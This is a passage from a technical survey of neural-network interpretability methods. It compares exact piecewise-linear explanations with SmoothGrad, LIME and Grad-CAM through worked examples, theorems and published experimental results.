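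Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, obtain the same pressure from a simpler unit. It has a fixed weight vector ŵ of length 1 and computes

‖x‖ · |cos(x, ŵ)|ᴮ · sign(cos(x, ŵ)),

where cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With B = 1 this is the ordinary product ŵ·x. With a larger B, the unit multiplies that product by |cos(x, ŵ)|ᴮ⁻¹, which shrinks the response to inputs that point elsewhere. Take B = 2 and the input (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. For ŵ = (1, 0) the cosine is 0.8, so the unit uses the weights (0.8, 0) and outputs 0.64. For ŵ = (0.8, 0.6), which is perfectly aligned, it outputs 1.

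In the first of these units, the second feature has a weight of zero, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the output from 0.64 to 0.60, because the input turns away from ŵ. A B-cos explanation therefore divides up the output exactly but doesn't predict what happens when a feature changes. With B = 2, this unit computes x₁²/‖x‖ for positive x₁, and its weights change whenever the input changes direction. B-cos networks are therefore not piecewise linear in the usual sense, although *SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) calls them that.

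B-cos networks have no biases, so there is no intercept to divide among the features. They receive each colour value together with its complement (R and 1 − R, for example), so that black pixels, whose values are zero, can still contribute to the output. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to networks with normalisation and attention layers, and reports accuracy on ImageNet similar to that of the standard versions.

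For tables of data, Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2024), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, separate the two jobs completely. A deep network reads the features and outputs the weights of a linear classifier, which then computes each class's logit:

z_c = w_{c,1}(x)x₁ + … + w_{c,M}(x)x_M + w_{c,0}(x).

A penalty on the absolute size of the weights favours explanations with few features. Kadra and colleagues first standardise the numerical features, so zero is the average and each contribution measures the effect of being above or below it.

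Across 35 classification problems with between 690 and 539,383 examples, the model's ranking was significantly better than that of logistic regression or a decision tree. It did not differ significantly from that of CatBoost, a strong method based on many trees, or of an ordinary network with the same architecture. When separating edible from poisonous mushrooms, where smell alone gives more than 98.5% accuracy, the model ranked every test case correctly and gave smell the largest contributions.

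A mesomorphic network has a curved decision boundary, even though each prediction comes from a linear formula. The network that produces the formula's weights uses smooth GELU units. If it used ReLU units, the weights would be linear in the input within each activation polytope, and multiplying them by the input would make the logits quadratic there.

### Explanations that come before the prediction

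The pointwise-interpretable networks, or PiNets, of Lobet and Chiaromonte have a similar formula:

y = a + π₁(x)z₁ + … + π_D(x)z_D.

An encoder extracts information from the input x, and a decoder turns that information into coefficients π. The network then multiplies each coefficient by a feature z, a step Lobet and Chiaromonte call a second look at the data. These features may be the original inputs or any others the user finds easy to interpret.

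The formula follows from a requirement called immediate precedence. The network must first produce the explanation, then compute the prediction directly from it by a simple operation such as a weighted sum. This rules out rationalisations that a network computes alongside its prediction, as well as explanations that affect the output through so many further steps that nobody can tell what a coefficient means. The features must also be unambiguous.

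Lobet and Chiaromonte criticise two of the earlier designs on these grounds. The weights of a B-cos network have to be computed afterwards by multiplying its layers together, and the network itself multiplies the pixels by weights in its first layer, not its last. Self-explaining networks combine weights and concepts at the end, but on images the concepts are learned and people may label them inconsistently. They add that if the concepts were clear, an ordinary last layer with fixed weights would be readable, so the weights would not need to vary.

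The local linear classifier of a ReLU network also does not meet the requirement, although its weights are exact for any input change that stays within the polytope. A PiNet's coefficients meet the requirement, but changing one pixel may change all of them. Which property matters more depends on whether the reader wants to know how the network produced this output or how a slightly different input would change it.

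An explanation can meet the requirement without being useful, as Lobet and Chiaromonte found in their own experiments. They trained PiNets to detect whether an image of simple shapes contained a triangle. With a poorly chosen decoder, the networks were accurate but their coefficient maps looked random. The encoder had apparently already computed the answer, and the decoder had output it in whatever pattern gave the right sum. The maps began to highlight the triangles when the decoder mirrored the encoder, building the map through a series of convolutions.

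They further improved the maps by feeding the input back in after multiplying it by its own map, and penalising any difference between the first map and the second. Averaging ten PiNets also helped, and the result is another PiNet whose coefficients are the averages. The most effective method was to supply 25 correct maps during training alongside 800 class labels, but they warn that this also lets a designer bias explanations.

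A more demanding task can also constrain the maps. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained a PiNet to predict how many pixels of a satellite image were under water, without showing it which ones. On new images, its map covered 80% of the water, compared with 90% for a similar network trained on hand-drawn maps. Its overlap with the true area, a measure that also penalizes false alarms, was 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for the other network.

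### The network behind the weights

The main objection to input-dependent linear models is that they don't explain where their weights come from. Kadra and colleagues describe the network that produces their weights as non-interpretable. Suppose it gives late payments a weight of 0.8 for one loan applicant and 0.3 for another. Each applicant can see how the features add up to a score, but neither can see why the weights differ. In a ReLU network the weights also come from a computation that is hard to follow, but the polytope's inequalities define exactly which inputs get the same weights, whereas input-dependent designs come with no such description.

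A feature can therefore affect the prediction without appearing in the explanation. Lobet and Chiaromonte describe a classifier whose map highlights only the cat in a photograph, although the network used a litter box next to the cat to produce the map. The prediction is the sum of the highlighted pixels, but the classifier might still fail on a cat in a field.

One reply is that nearby inputs get similar weights, so the explanation is not arbitrary. Kadra and colleagues say that their network learns this without a special penalty. They took the linear classifier generated for one input and used it on the ten nearest neighbours from each class. It classified 84% of these neighbours correctly, and 77% when they used a hundred. Even to close neighbours, then, the weights carry over only partly.

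Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's penalty enforces similarity directly, but only for the weights. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) found small changes to an input that substantially changed the explanation without changing the prediction. The instability came from the stage that turns the input into concepts, which the penalty does not stabilise.

B-cos networks, by contrast, have no separate network for producing weights. The matrices of the layers that classify the image multiply out to W(x), so the explanation comes from the same layers as the decision. Alignment makes W(x) look like the object in question. A reader still cannot tell in advance which weights a new image will get, and Wolf and colleagues conclude for this reason that B-cos networks lack global interpretability. Their own network, SIC, compares the features of a new image with those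 of a few stored training images per class and adds up the similarities, using B-cos layers to show which pixels account for each one. The stored images are fixed, so a reader can inspect them once and know that every prediction will use them.

*Attri-Net* (Sun, Woerner and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps its final weights the same for every patient. For each disease, a network produces a map of the changes that would make a chest X-ray look free of it, and a logistic regression predicts the disease from that map alone, which meets the requirement of immediate precedence. Because the regression weights are shared, people can study them together with the average map for each disease. When the researchers added misleading marks to the training images, these global explanations showed that the model had learned to use the marks. On three X-ray datasets, *Attri-Net* was about as accurate as the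 best standard models.

Lobet and Chiaromonte require only that the network output its result in a form from which the prediction follows, and they rely on the decoder and the training to make that form meaningful. They do not claim to explain the encoder. This aim is reasonable for checking a single decision. Checking a claim about every input, such as "a late payment never helps an applicant", would still require analysing the network that produces the weights, and if that network uses smooth units, there is no finite list of linear pieces to check.

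## What LIME, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad compute on such a network

We know the exact weights a piecewise-linear network applies at every input, so we can work out what LIME, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad return and compare it with what the network computes.

### SmoothGrad averages over polytopes

To explain an image x, SmoothGrad adds random noise to it n times, takes the gradient of the class score S at each noisy copy, and averages the results:

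(1/n) [∇S(x + ε₁) + … + ∇S(x + εₙ)],

where each ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

In a piecewise-linear network, the gradient at each noisy copy of the input is the weight vector of the polytope containing that copy. As the number of copies grows, SmoothGrad's average of these gradients therefore approaches the sum of all the polytopes' weight vectors, each multiplied by the probability that a noisy copy lands in that polytope.

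The point (0.7, 0.7) in the small network lies on the line x₁ = x₂, with weights (−1, 5) on one side and (2, 2) on the other. If the noise is small, half of the noisy copies land on each side and SmoothGrad returns the average, (0.5, 3.5), which matches neither polytope's weights. Averaging can also change a weight's sign at points off the line. At (0.7, 0.65) the exact weight of x₁ is −1, but with σ = 0.1 about 36% of the copies cross the line, and SmoothGrad gives x₁ a weight of about 0.07.

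Smilkov and colleagues wanted an average because they saw the derivatives for one pixel change sharply along a short path between two images that look identical to a person. The network classified every image on the path correctly. From this they concluded that the speckles in ordinary gradient maps may come from essentially meaningless local variation, though they allowed that the speckles might be faithful. For a ReLU network the speckles are faithful, as long as the change to the image is small enough. SmoothGrad therefore discards correct information, though people may not be able to use it.

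The best argument for averaging is that people often care about changes that extend beyond one polytope. The two nearly identical loan applicants described earlier, at (0.61, 0.60) and (0.59, 0.60), had exact x₁ weights of −1 and 2. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives them more similar weights, 0.28 and 0.41. For the first applicant, raising x₁ by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.10, and lowering x₁ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.17. The exact weight predicts the first change correctly but is wrong by 0.27 about the second, while the averaged weight is wrong by 0.13 and 0.14. Which weight is better depends on whether the applicant is asking about one direction or the whole neighbourhood.

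For images, the neighbourhood is far larger than any one polytope. In the ordinary digit network that Lee and colleagues trained, the median image was 0.0006 from the nearest face of its polytope. Noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves an image about 0.1 towards or away from that face, more than 150 times the median distance. About half of the noisy copies of a typical image cross that face, and the rest can also cross faces created by the network's other units. The polytope that contains the image therefore probably contributes very little to its SmoothGrad map.

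SmoothGrad's average is also the exact gradient of a different function, the network's score after blurring with Gaussian noise. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) disputes that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient, and describes the result as approximately the ordinary gradient plus a series of higher-order derivatives. That description does not fit a ReLU network, because all the higher derivatives are zero inside a polytope. At (0.7, 0.65) the series would therefore give the exact weight of −1, whereas SmoothGrad returns 0.07. The difference comes entirely from the nearby face, where the derivatives do not exist.

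### LIME fits one linear model to several polytopes

LIME does not need gradients. Ribeiro and colleagues describe each input by a list z′ of components that are present or absent, such as words or patches of an image. LIME switches components off at random, converts each list back to a real input z, and records the classifier's output f(z). It then looks for a linear model g that makes

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

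small while giving at most K components a non-zero weight. The proximity weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) makes a sample count for less the further it lies from the original input x. Finding the best K components exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

For numerical features one can add Gaussian noise instead of switching components off. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied this version, which they call C-LIME. It has no proximity weights, because Gaussian samples already cluster around the input, and no limit on the number of features. They proved that with enough samples it gives the same explanation as SmoothGrad with the same noise. If the noise is independent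 with variance σ², both methods give feature i the weight

cov(f(a), aᵢ) / σ²,

where a is a noisy copy of the input.

A single ReLU unit at z = 0 shows why the average slope over noisy copies equals the slope of a line fitted to them. The unit's slope is 0 for half of the copies and 1 for the other half, so the average is 1/2. The fitted line's slope is the covariance of the noise ε with max{0, ε}, divided by σ². Only positive values of ε contribute to that covariance, and they account for half of the variance, so this slope is also 1/2. Stein's lemma, a theorem about Gaussian variables, extends this equality to other functions and to many inputs. A linear fit to Gaussian samples at (0.7, 0.7) in the small network therefore also gives (0.5, 3.5).

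However, C-LIME needs more samples than SmoothGrad, because each evaluation of the classifier gives a single number, while each gradient contains a weight for every feature. The sample size that Agarwal and colleagues derive grows roughly in proportion to the number of features for C-LIME, but only with the logarithm of that number for SmoothGrad. In experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than the derived sizes, and SmoothGrad still converged faster.

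Agarwal and colleagues also proved that the shared explanation is stable. If no gradient is longer than G, moving the input by a distance r changes the explanation by at most Gr/(2σ). In the small network G is about 5.1, so when σ = 0.1, moving the input by 0.01 changes the explanation by at most about 0.25. But the exact weights change by 4.2 when an input crosses the line x₁ = x₂, however short the step. Stability alone is not evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation that never changed would also be stable.

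The equivalence does not cover LIME with its usual limit on the number of features. With K = 1 at (0.7, 0.7), the fit would keep x₂ with a weight of 3.5 and drop x₁. A reader might wrongly conclude that x₁ has no effect there.

### Switching features and superpixels off

The version of LIME usually used for images switches components of the image on and off. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) analyses the default procedure, which divides the image into superpixels (small patches of similar colour) and switches each one off with probability 1/2. Switching a superpixel off replaces its pixels with their average colour or, if the user prefers, with a fixed colour such as black.

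A typical sample has half of its superpixels turned off, and with the default settings it still has about half the weight of the unchanged image. LIME's "local" model is therefore fitted to images with much of their detail missing, which almost certainly lie in different polytopes from the unchanged image.

We can see the effect in the small network by treating each feature at (0.8, 0.6) as a superpixel and setting it to zero when it is off. (LIME normally explains a probability, but using the score makes the comparison with the exact weights simpler.)

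| x₁ | x₂ | Units on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | both | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0 | h₂ only | −1.9 |
| 0 | 0.6 | neither | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | neither | 0.5 |

If all four samples count equally, the best linear fit has coefficients of −1.1 for x₁ and 1.3 for x₂. With LIME's default proximity weights, the last row has almost no influence, and the coefficients are about 0.2 and 2.6. The exact contributions are −0.8 and 3.0. The sign of x₁'s coefficient depends on the proximity weights because removing x₁ lowers the score when x₂ is present and raises it when x₂ is absent. At the input being explained, the equal-weight fit predicts a score of 0.05 instead of 0.7.

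None of this happens when the model is linear over all the samples. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that a superpixel's coefficient then approaches the sum over its pixels of each pixel's weight times the difference between the pixel's value and its replacement value. This limit is the superpixel's exact contribution and does not depend on the proximity weights. LIME would therefore agree with the local linear classifier if every perturbed image stayed in one activation polytope.

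LIME's coefficients still depend on the replacement colour. Suppose a linear classifier gives every pixel in a superpixel the same weight, such as one that measures brightness. By default, LIME replaces those pixels with their average colour, which leaves the score unchanged, so the superpixel gets a coefficient of zero even if its brightness decided the class. If LIME replaced them with black, the same superpixel could get the largest coefficient in the image.

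LIME's coefficients also depend on where the superpixel boundaries fall. Garreau and Mardaoui consider a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies in one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1. If it extends over p superpixels, each gets about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹ when all samples have nearly equal weight. So if the shape lies almost entirely in one superpixel but barely touches a second, both get about 1/2 and appear equally important.

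Garreau and Mardaoui also found that, for smooth enough models, LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. In a ReLU network, the two methods should agree when the weights along the line from the image to its replacement differ little from those at LIME's samples. They compared the five superpixels that each method ranked highest, dividing the number in both lists by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers, both on small photographs. For three large classifiers on full-size photographs, it was between 0.35 and 0.43, compared with 0.05 for random choices. LIME used 1,000 evaluations per image and integrated gradients only 20, so integrated gradients is the more efficient choice when gradients are available and rough agreement is enough.

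Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a sparse linear model may not be faithful if the classifier is highly non-linear near the input. They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the perturbed samples and showing the result to the user. In the four-row example, this check would reveal the poor fit under equal weights, but it would miss the problem with the default weights, because three samples have nearly all the weight and a plane fits any three samples perfectly.

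### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM starts from the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. Each map Aᵏ is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one filter responds at each position in the image. Selvaraju and colleagues average the gradient of the class score over all positions of a map, which gives the map a single weight αₖ. The heat map is then

ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …).

If the layers after the feature maps are piecewise linear, the score is an exact linear function of the maps as long as no later unit switches. We can therefore compare the heat map with exact contributions. Suppose there are two 2 × 2 maps with the following values and gradients.

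| Position | A¹ | Gradient for A¹ | A² | Gradient for A² | Exact contribution | Grad-CAM before ReLU | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 4 | 0 | −2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

The gradients for A¹ average 1 and those for A² average −2, so the Grad-CAM map is ReLU(A¹ − 2A²). The first filter counts for the class at the top left and against it at the bottom right, but averaging its gradients removes this difference. Grad-CAM therefore highlights both corners equally, although the top left adds 8 to the score and the bottom right subtracts 2. The final ReLU sets the map to zero at the two positions where the second filter responds, so the viewer cannot tell that they lowered the score.

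Selvaraju and colleagues include the ReLU because they want only the areas that support the class. They report that without it, the maps sometimes highlight more than the object and locate it less well. This is a good reason if the aim is to find the object, but someone who wants to know why the score was not higher needs the negative values.

Grad-CAM's map for the VGG classifier has only 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. Software enlarges the map by interpolation, which makes it look smooth but adds no information about individual pixels. A value in a late layer may also depend on a much larger part of the image than the block where it appears.

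In networks that average each feature map over all positions and then apply a linear layer, the gradient is the same at every position within each feature map, so averaging it to get αₖ loses no information. Without the final ReLU, the values of the heat map would add up to the class score minus its intercept. For such networks, Grad-CAM describes the last step almost exactly, but it does not explain how the earlier layers produced the feature maps.

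### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

A map can look convincing because it follows the outlines in the photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether maps depend on the network's training. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working from the last layer back to the first, and measured how much the maps changed. They also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method's maps stay the same, it cannot be explaining what the network learned.

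Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by guided backpropagation's output. SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially when the labels were random, but Adebayo and colleagues did not list it among the methods that passed. They did not test LIME.

Adebayo and colleagues list Grad-CAM among the methods that passed their sanity checks, but later papers sometimes report this result wrongly. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites sanity checks as evidence that the maps of methods like Grad-CAM are only weakly tied to the learned weights. There is some reason for caution, because by one measure of visual similarity, Grad-CAM's maps on the Inception v3 classifier changed about as little as those of the methods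 that failed.

An explanation can also pass this test and be wrong about every feature. If we reversed the sign of every exact weight, the result would still change whenever the network changed, so it would pass.

Whether a method fails the first test may depend on the images as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images, as did the plain gradient. Both methods highlighted the object that the network had learned to recognise, and their maps for a random network looked different. The original test can be hard to interpret because a faithful map and an edge detector may highlight the same pixels when an image contains a single object.

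Adebayo and colleagues also explain why gradient maps can look like outlines even for a random network. In a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over an image, applies ReLU and adds up the results, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are on. The same units are on around every pixel in an even area of the image, so the gradient is constant there, but it changes at an edge because different units are on. Since the network is piecewise linear, these gradients are its exact local weights, so a map that looks like the output of an edge detector may still be faithful.

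Another check compares networks that do the same job. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained small networks on top of six pretrained image classifiers to predict how authentic people had found AI-generated pictures. They then computed maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a third method that masks pixels. Ten versions of the same architecture usually gave similar maps, but different architectures mostly disagreed, even when they predicted the ratings about equally well. The methods may not be at fault, since the networks may use different parts of the image, in which case their exact weights would differ too. The result is mainly a reason not to treat one network's map as an explanation of how people judge pictures.

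### Classifiers built to mislead LIME

LIME evaluates the classifier mainly on artificial inputs, which can look quite different from real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this with a classifier that discriminates against real people but does not discriminate on the artificial inputs. In their experiments on crime and credit data, the classifiers based every decision about a real person on race or gender, but the explanations did not flag that feature as important for anyone.

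Their attack works on LIME and on SHAP, a method from game theory that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. SmoothGrad also uses artificial inputs, so it may have a similar weakness, but they did not study it or Grad-CAM. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence for LIME and SHAP.

Exact rewriting describes the polytopes that contain real people, so artificial inputs cannot distort it. But someone who reads only the weights could still miss discrimination. Suppose a network codes gender as 0 or 1, and its score changes only as that feature goes from 0.4 to 0.6. Every real applicant lies in a polytope where gender has a weight of zero, although switching the applicant's gender would change the decision. The difference appears in the intercepts, so an auditor has to compare the polytopes on the two sides or change the feature and run the network again.

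### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular attributions need not reveal anything about how a network behaves near an input. Their main theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, for a model that is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, but the theorem does not cover LIME, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

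An example with one feature illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose one function is f(t) = t, and another rises as 3t up to t = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − t. Both are 0 at the baseline t = 0 and 1 at the input t = 1, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But at t = 1 the first function is rising and the second is falling, so the score does not show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output.

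Bilodeau and colleagues show that if a class of models is rich enough, as ReLU networks are, one can always build two models with the same score but different behaviour near the input. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some network has both, because one can adjust the network far from the input until it gets that score. A rule that uses only the score to distinguish two kinds of local behaviour therefore has no better worst-case guarantee than random guessing.

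Training may never produce these awkward networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran tests on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether each method's attributions could be used to predict if raising a feature would increase the network's output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a Gaussian version of LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images. The experiment did not include Grad-CAM.

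On images, the exact weights, which are the plain gradients, do as badly as the approximations. This is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' proof that the gradient always detects sensitivity to a small enough change. In a ReLU network, a change is small enough if it keeps the input inside the same polytope. Changing a pixel by 10% of its range probably takes most images out of their polytope.

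They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. In their example, the question is whether a slowly varying model is sensitive to ten pixels of a watermark, and about 20,000 runs detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time without false alarms. For a ReLU network, one can get an exact answer for one feature, because the score along a line has finitely many straight pieces. Listing those pieces shows things that no single attribution can, such as where raising x₁ stops increasing the score in the small network.

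*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is worse than Bilodeau and colleagues suggest, because it also occurs in very simple functions. According to its theorems, a single group of correlated features is enough to make accurate scores for individual features impossible. Scoring whole groups of features avoids this problem. LIME's superpixels are such groups, but LIME chooses them by colour and position, so they may not match the groups that affect the network's output.

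### Repairs that use piecewise-linear functions

The error in the small network comes from fitting a straight line across a bend, so one fix is to let the surrogate bend too. *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* (ICML 2026) introduces PL-LIME, which does this for tabular data. PL-LIME gives each feature a piecewise-linear effect anchored at the explained input and shrinks these effects so that only a few features remain, whereas LIME selects features in a separate step from the fit. The paper reports that PL-LIME fits the model better near the input and gives more stable explanations than LIME.

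Suppose each feature's effect has one bend, at the explained input (0.7, 0.7). If only x₁ changes, the network's slope is 2 below 0.7 and −1 above. If only x₂ changes, it is 5 below and 2 above. Reporting these four slopes would be much more informative than reporting their averages, 0.5 and 3.5. But adding the separate effects fails when both features change, because the bend depends on the difference between the features, which a sum of one-feature effects cannot represent. If both features rise by 0.1, the separate effects add up to −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, but the network's score rises by 0.4 because the input stays on the line x₁ = x₂.

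Another repair rewrites the network as the difference between two simpler functions, g − h. Neither function ever decreases when an input rises, and both are convex. The conversion uses the identity

ReLU(p − n) = max(p, n) − n,

where p collects the terms with positive weights and n those with negative weights. Applied to every unit in turn, it changes no output. For the small network it gives

g = 2 max(x₁ + x₂, 1) + 3x₂ + 0.5

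h = 3 max(x₁, x₂) + 2.

At (0.8, 0.6) the weights are (2, 5) for g and (3, 0) for h, and their difference is (−1, 5). When the input crosses the line x₁ = x₂, the weights of g stay the same and those of h change to (0, 3). The jump in the weight of x₁ from −1 to 2 therefore comes only from h. Averaging over noisy copies of the input at (0.7, 0.7) gives weights of (2, 5) for g and (1.5, 1.5) for h, so a reader can see that the averaging has blurred h and left g exact.

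Because no weight in g or h is negative, positive and negative gradients cannot cancel when a method averages them within one function, the way they did in the first feature map of the Grad-CAM example. Convexity also makes each function easier to read, because its value is the largest among those of its linear pieces, so one can find the piece that applies without checking any inequalities.

The split is not unique, however. Adding the same increasing linear function to both g and h changes no prediction, so a map of g alone can mislead in the same way as the weights of a single class. The identity above gives one split, but it depends on how the network computes its score. Both functions can also grow from layer to layer because nothing cancels inside them, and in a deep network rounding errors may then exceed the small difference between them that determines the class.

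## Measured comparisons and what people can do with the explanations

Several experiments compare exact or built-in explanations with post-hoc ones. They differ in what they measure, which may be agreement with the network, similarity of explanations for similar inputs, the effect of removing features, or overlap with an object in the image. Which method performs best depends a good deal on the measure.

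### Agreement with the network

Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on their two clothing tasks, using networks with 784 inputs and only ten hidden units. LIME was too slow to explain every test image within 24 hours, so they drew 600 at random for each task. For each image, they compared the network's probability with the outputs of OpenBox's local classifier and LIME's linear model.

OpenBox's predictions matched the network's on every image. LIME's predictions differed somewhat from the network's on boots and bags and greatly on coats and pullovers, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1. The results appear as curves, without an average error.

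OpenBox's perfect score follows from its construction, so a mismatch would have meant a programming error. LIME's errors are a real finding, but the set-up caused some of them. LIME fitted a linear function to a probability, which follows an S-shaped curve even inside one polytope. The log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of two class probabilities) are linear there, so fitting them would have been fairer.

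In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (2019), Cong, Chu and colleagues made this change and moved to larger networks, with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 100 units and ten classes. They also took on the harder problem of explaining models that many companies offer only through an API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns class probabilities but hides the weights. Their method, OpenAPI, recovers the exact local weights from the probabilities alone.

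With d features, the log-odds of two classes inside a polytope are a linear function with d weights and an intercept. Querying the input and d others from the same polytope is enough to determine them, but the user doesn't know where the polytope ends. OpenAPI therefore queries one extra input. If all d + 2 values fit one linear function, that function is correct with probability 1. Otherwise, OpenAPI halves the width of the cube it samples from and starts again.

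Suppose an API returns only the logistic function of the small network's score, which is 0.7 at (0.8, 0.6). Querying (0.8, 0.6), (0.9, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.7) gives log-odds of 0.7, 0.6 and 1.2, which fit −x₁ + 5x₂ − 1.5. At a fourth point, (0.7, 0.75), this formula gives 1.55, but the API's answer corresponds to 1.4, because the point is on the other side of the line x₁ = x₂. The formula is correct at (0.8, 0.6), but someone who sees only the API's answers can't know that, so OpenAPI would try again with points closer to (0.8, 0.6).

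On the two networks, OpenAPI needed an average of 10.3 rounds for clothing images and 10.8 for handwritten digits. Each round uses 785 new inputs, so each image takes more than 8,000 queries on average. By the tenth round, no pixel differs from the original by more than about 0.002, or half a grey level. An API that accepts only ordinary image files could not receive such inputs, and rounding the output probabilities might erase the differences between them. The method looks more practical for tables of numbers, where 20 features would need only 21 new queries per round.

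Cong and colleagues also measured how far each method's weights were from the true ones. OpenAPI had the smallest error on every model, but ZOO, a simpler method that estimates each weight by moving one feature slightly up and down, often came close. When ZOO moved features by 0.0001, its samples left the polytope for only 0.5% of the clothing images and 1% of the digits. Much smaller steps made all the fixed-distance methods less accurate, because the computer could not represent such tiny changes in probability precisely.

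LIME did much better with ordinary least squares than with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. At very small distances, ridge regression returned almost the same value everywhere. LIME's disagreement with the exact weights seems to come mostly from where it samples and how it fits, since another method can recover the weights without access to them.

### Similar explanations for similar inputs

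In the nearest-neighbour test described earlier, OpenBox's weights pointed in the same direction for about half of the image pairs. LIME's explanations, which Chu and colleagues computed for the same images, were less alike within pairs. They conclude that LIME was less consistent on all instances, but they sorted the two sets of results separately before plotting them. The graph therefore compares two distributions and does not show which method was more consistent on a given image.

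The small networks also helped OpenBox. They had 78 and 23 polytopes containing training data, so neighbouring inputs often shared a polytope, which guarantees them identical explanations. In the digit networks that Barua and colleagues trained, nearly every image had its own polytope, so this guarantee would hardly ever apply.

Cong and colleagues found OpenAPI more consistent than three gradient methods on their larger networks. Those methods had full access to the weights, so approximation alone does not explain the difference. OpenAPI explains a class by averaging the differences between that class's weights and those of each other class, and these differences are constant inside a polytope. The gradient of a softmax probability varies within a polytope because it also depends on the current probabilities. The researchers say that gradient explanations vary from input to input, which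 suggests that the team differentiated probabilities. Differentiating the log-odds would have given OpenAPI's weights exactly.

LIME and SHAP rely on random samples, so their explanations can also change from run to run for the same input. Barua and colleagues explained 15 test examples from each of five datasets 50 times, with different random seeds, using networks with layers of 16, 8 and 4 units. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings of the features are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The last two columns compare average importance over the whole test set.

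| Data | Features | LIME, different seeds | SHAP, different seeds | LIME and Re3 | SHAP and Re3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wheat seeds | 7 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Phone motion sensors | 6 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Diabetes survey | 16 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Spam emails | 57 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Re3 scored 1 on every dataset, as any method without a random step would on a fixed network. LIME's instability is still a practical problem. On the spam data, its top-ranked feature changed 648 times over the 50 runs. A company could not responsibly give a customer an explanation that depends on the random seed. Taking more samples should reduce the problem but would make LIME slower.

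Re3's weights come from the network itself, so the agreement in the last two columns is better evidence about LIME and SHAP than about Re3, though Barua and colleagues treat it as support for Re3. Perfect agreement on the iris data is less impressive because four features can be ranked in only 24 ways. Averaging also hides disagreement about individual cases. On the spam data, two runs of LIME on one email had almost nothing in common, yet LIME's average ranking correlated at 0.48 with Re3's.

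Even a stable explanation may not explain what its reader thinks it does. The VGG networks that Re Depaolini and Hasson trained predicted people's ratings of authenticity mainly by tracking image quality, so a reader would learn little about authenticity from a map of what influenced the predictions.

### Removing the top-ranked features

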